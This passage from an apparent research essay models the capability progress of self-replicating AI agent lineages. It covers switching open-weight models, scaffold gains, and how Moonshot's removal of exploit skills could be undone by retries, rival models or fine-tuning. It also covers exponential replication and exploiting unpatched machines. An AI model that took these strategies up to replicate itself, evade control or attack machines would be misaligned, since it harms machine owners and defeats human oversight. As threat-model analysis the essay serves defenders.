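If the trend continues, the newest public model m months from now will have a horizon 2^(m/3.6) times as long as today's. After 12 months the factor is 10.1, which would take the horizon from 27 hours to about 272, or nearly seven working weeks. A scaffold that multiplies a model's horizon by s makes up for

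3.6 × log₂(s)

months of progress. If it doubles the horizon, it recovers 3.6 months. To recover the whole year, it would have to multiply the horizon by ten.

The table compares four lineages after a year. It assumes that open-weight models stay four months behind on this measure.

| Lineage | Horizon after a year | How many times shorter than the newest public model's |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps today's best public model | 27 hours | 10 |
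| Keeps it and doubles its horizon with a better scaffold | 54 hours | 5 |
| Keeps a model that is four months behind today | 12.5 hours | 22 |
| Always switches to the best open-weight model | 126 hours | 2.2 |

The first two lineages would need either a stolen model or a provider that kept serving an old one. The fourth lineage does better than either of them without improving its scaffold, if it can afford the hardware for each new model.

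It is generous to assume that a scaffold doubles the horizon. METR found no clear advantage for Claude Code or Codex over its own simple scaffolds. The example also assumes that nobody else adopts the better scaffold. If it works equally well for users of the newest model, their horizon doubles too and the gap is tenfold again.

The result depends heavily on the doubling time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, and a 10% change in either direction would keep the gap between 8-fold and 13-fold. The horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but an error that affects every model equally doesn't change the gap.

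A different trend would change the gap more. After a year, the gap would be about 4.5-fold with the 5.5-month doubling time from Mozilla's fit for closed models, or 3.3-fold with METR's old estimate of 7 months. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing budgets, but METR's November figure does not show a slowdown yet.

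The same multiple can also be harder to achieve from some starting horizons than from others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI systems. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A lineage on a very small model might multiply its horizon with modest improvements that would do little for one already at 27 hours.

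During the year, the lineage that keeps its model falls behind the people and programs it competes with because they have moved to newer models, even though it doesn't get worse at anything itself.

### Lowering the ceiling for one skill

Developers can also decide what a step contains. Moonshot noticed that Kimi kept getting better at exploiting software flaws during the later stages of training. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company traced this to security material mixed in with general training data and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. It removed both before the open release and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

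Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the cuts. Each had three attempts at every task, and a task counted as solved only if the agent could run code of its choice on the target software. The version without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released model solved 81%. The released model therefore failed twice as many tasks, but it was still far better than K3.

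The cut is small enough that extra attempts could make up for it. If all the tasks were equally hard and the attempts independent, the two scores would correspond to success rates of 54% and 43% per attempt. The released model would then need five attempts per task instead of three to beat the other version's 90.5%. Tasks differ in difficulty, so this estimate is too optimistic for the hardest ones. But repeated attempts help most when an agent can easily check whether one worked, as it can with exploits.

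A lineage could also use another model for this one skill. Moonshot reports that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model, scored 85.7% on the same test. One developer's restraint limits how well any lineage can perform the skill only if no other open-weight model is better at it.

Fine-tuning could probably restore much of what Moonshot removed. Security advisories and programming exercises are widely available, and a test of whether an exploit worked supplies the reward for reinforcement learning. The model already succeeds often enough to learn from its successes. The main difficulty is the model's size. Even training an adapter requires the full model in memory, so the lineage would need more hardware than it takes to run the model.

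Experiments on a different subject suggest that removing data can work better when it happens earlier. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text related to biological threats from all the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models then resisted fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of such text. But they could still use the missing information when it appeared in their context, so a scaffold could look it up for them. Moonshot made its cuts only in the later stages, after the base model had presumably been trained on a good deal of text about computer security, so its cuts should be easier to reverse.

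### Who gains from a switch

A new open-weight model is available to every lineage and to everyone trying to stop them. If all the lineages adopt it at the same time, each becomes more capable, but none gains an advantage over the others.

A shared improvement can even speed up competition between lineages, so that the faster-growing one displaces the other sooner. Suppose one lineage doubles in number every 10 days and another every 12, with plenty of free machines. After 60 days the first will have grown 64-fold and the second 32-fold, so the ratio of the first to the second will have doubled. If a new model then lets both copy themselves twice as fast, they will grow 4,096-fold and 1,024-fold over the next 60 days, and the ratio will quadruple.

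In practice, lineages wouldn't all switch at the same time. One with money for large servers could adopt a model that others couldn't run, and one whose control code can load any model might switch within hours while another needed weeks of repairs. Selection would then favour lineages that are better able to switch, even though the new model gives no lineage an advantage over the others that run it.

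Defenders have an advantage because they can use closed models. If the gap on hacking skills is six or seven months, a company can search its own software with a stronger model before any open-weight model of that strength exists. But machines stay vulnerable until their owners install the fixes. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 produced working exploits for six releases of the Firefox browser from fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. A lineage with a weaker model can do damage during such delays.

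### What a lineage keeps when it switches

Most of a scaffold should still work after a change of model. A program that restarts failed servers works the same way whichever model calls it, and a list of useful websites remains useful. Some of the scaffolds that automated searches developed with one model also improved the performance of other models. Moonshot ran most of its tests of Kimi K3.1 Pro in Claude Code, a scaffold built for a competitor's models, and the model still scored close to the best closed models on several programming tasks.

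But the benefit can shrink, as it did with the Darwin Gödel Machine's Polyglot scaffold. Some inherited instructions will only correct mistakes the new model doesn't make, and they take up room in its context window. A lineage that has spent a year adapting its prompts to one model may have to discard many of them.

A lineage that switched models would lose more of what it had learned through fine-tuning. An adapter won't fit a model whose matrices have a different size, and even if the sizes match, the same changes to the weights will usually have a different effect. The lineage can keep its training examples and reuse them, but it has to train the new model itself. If it expects a better open-weight model every few months, it may do better to write down what it learns than to train that knowledge into weights it will soon abandon.
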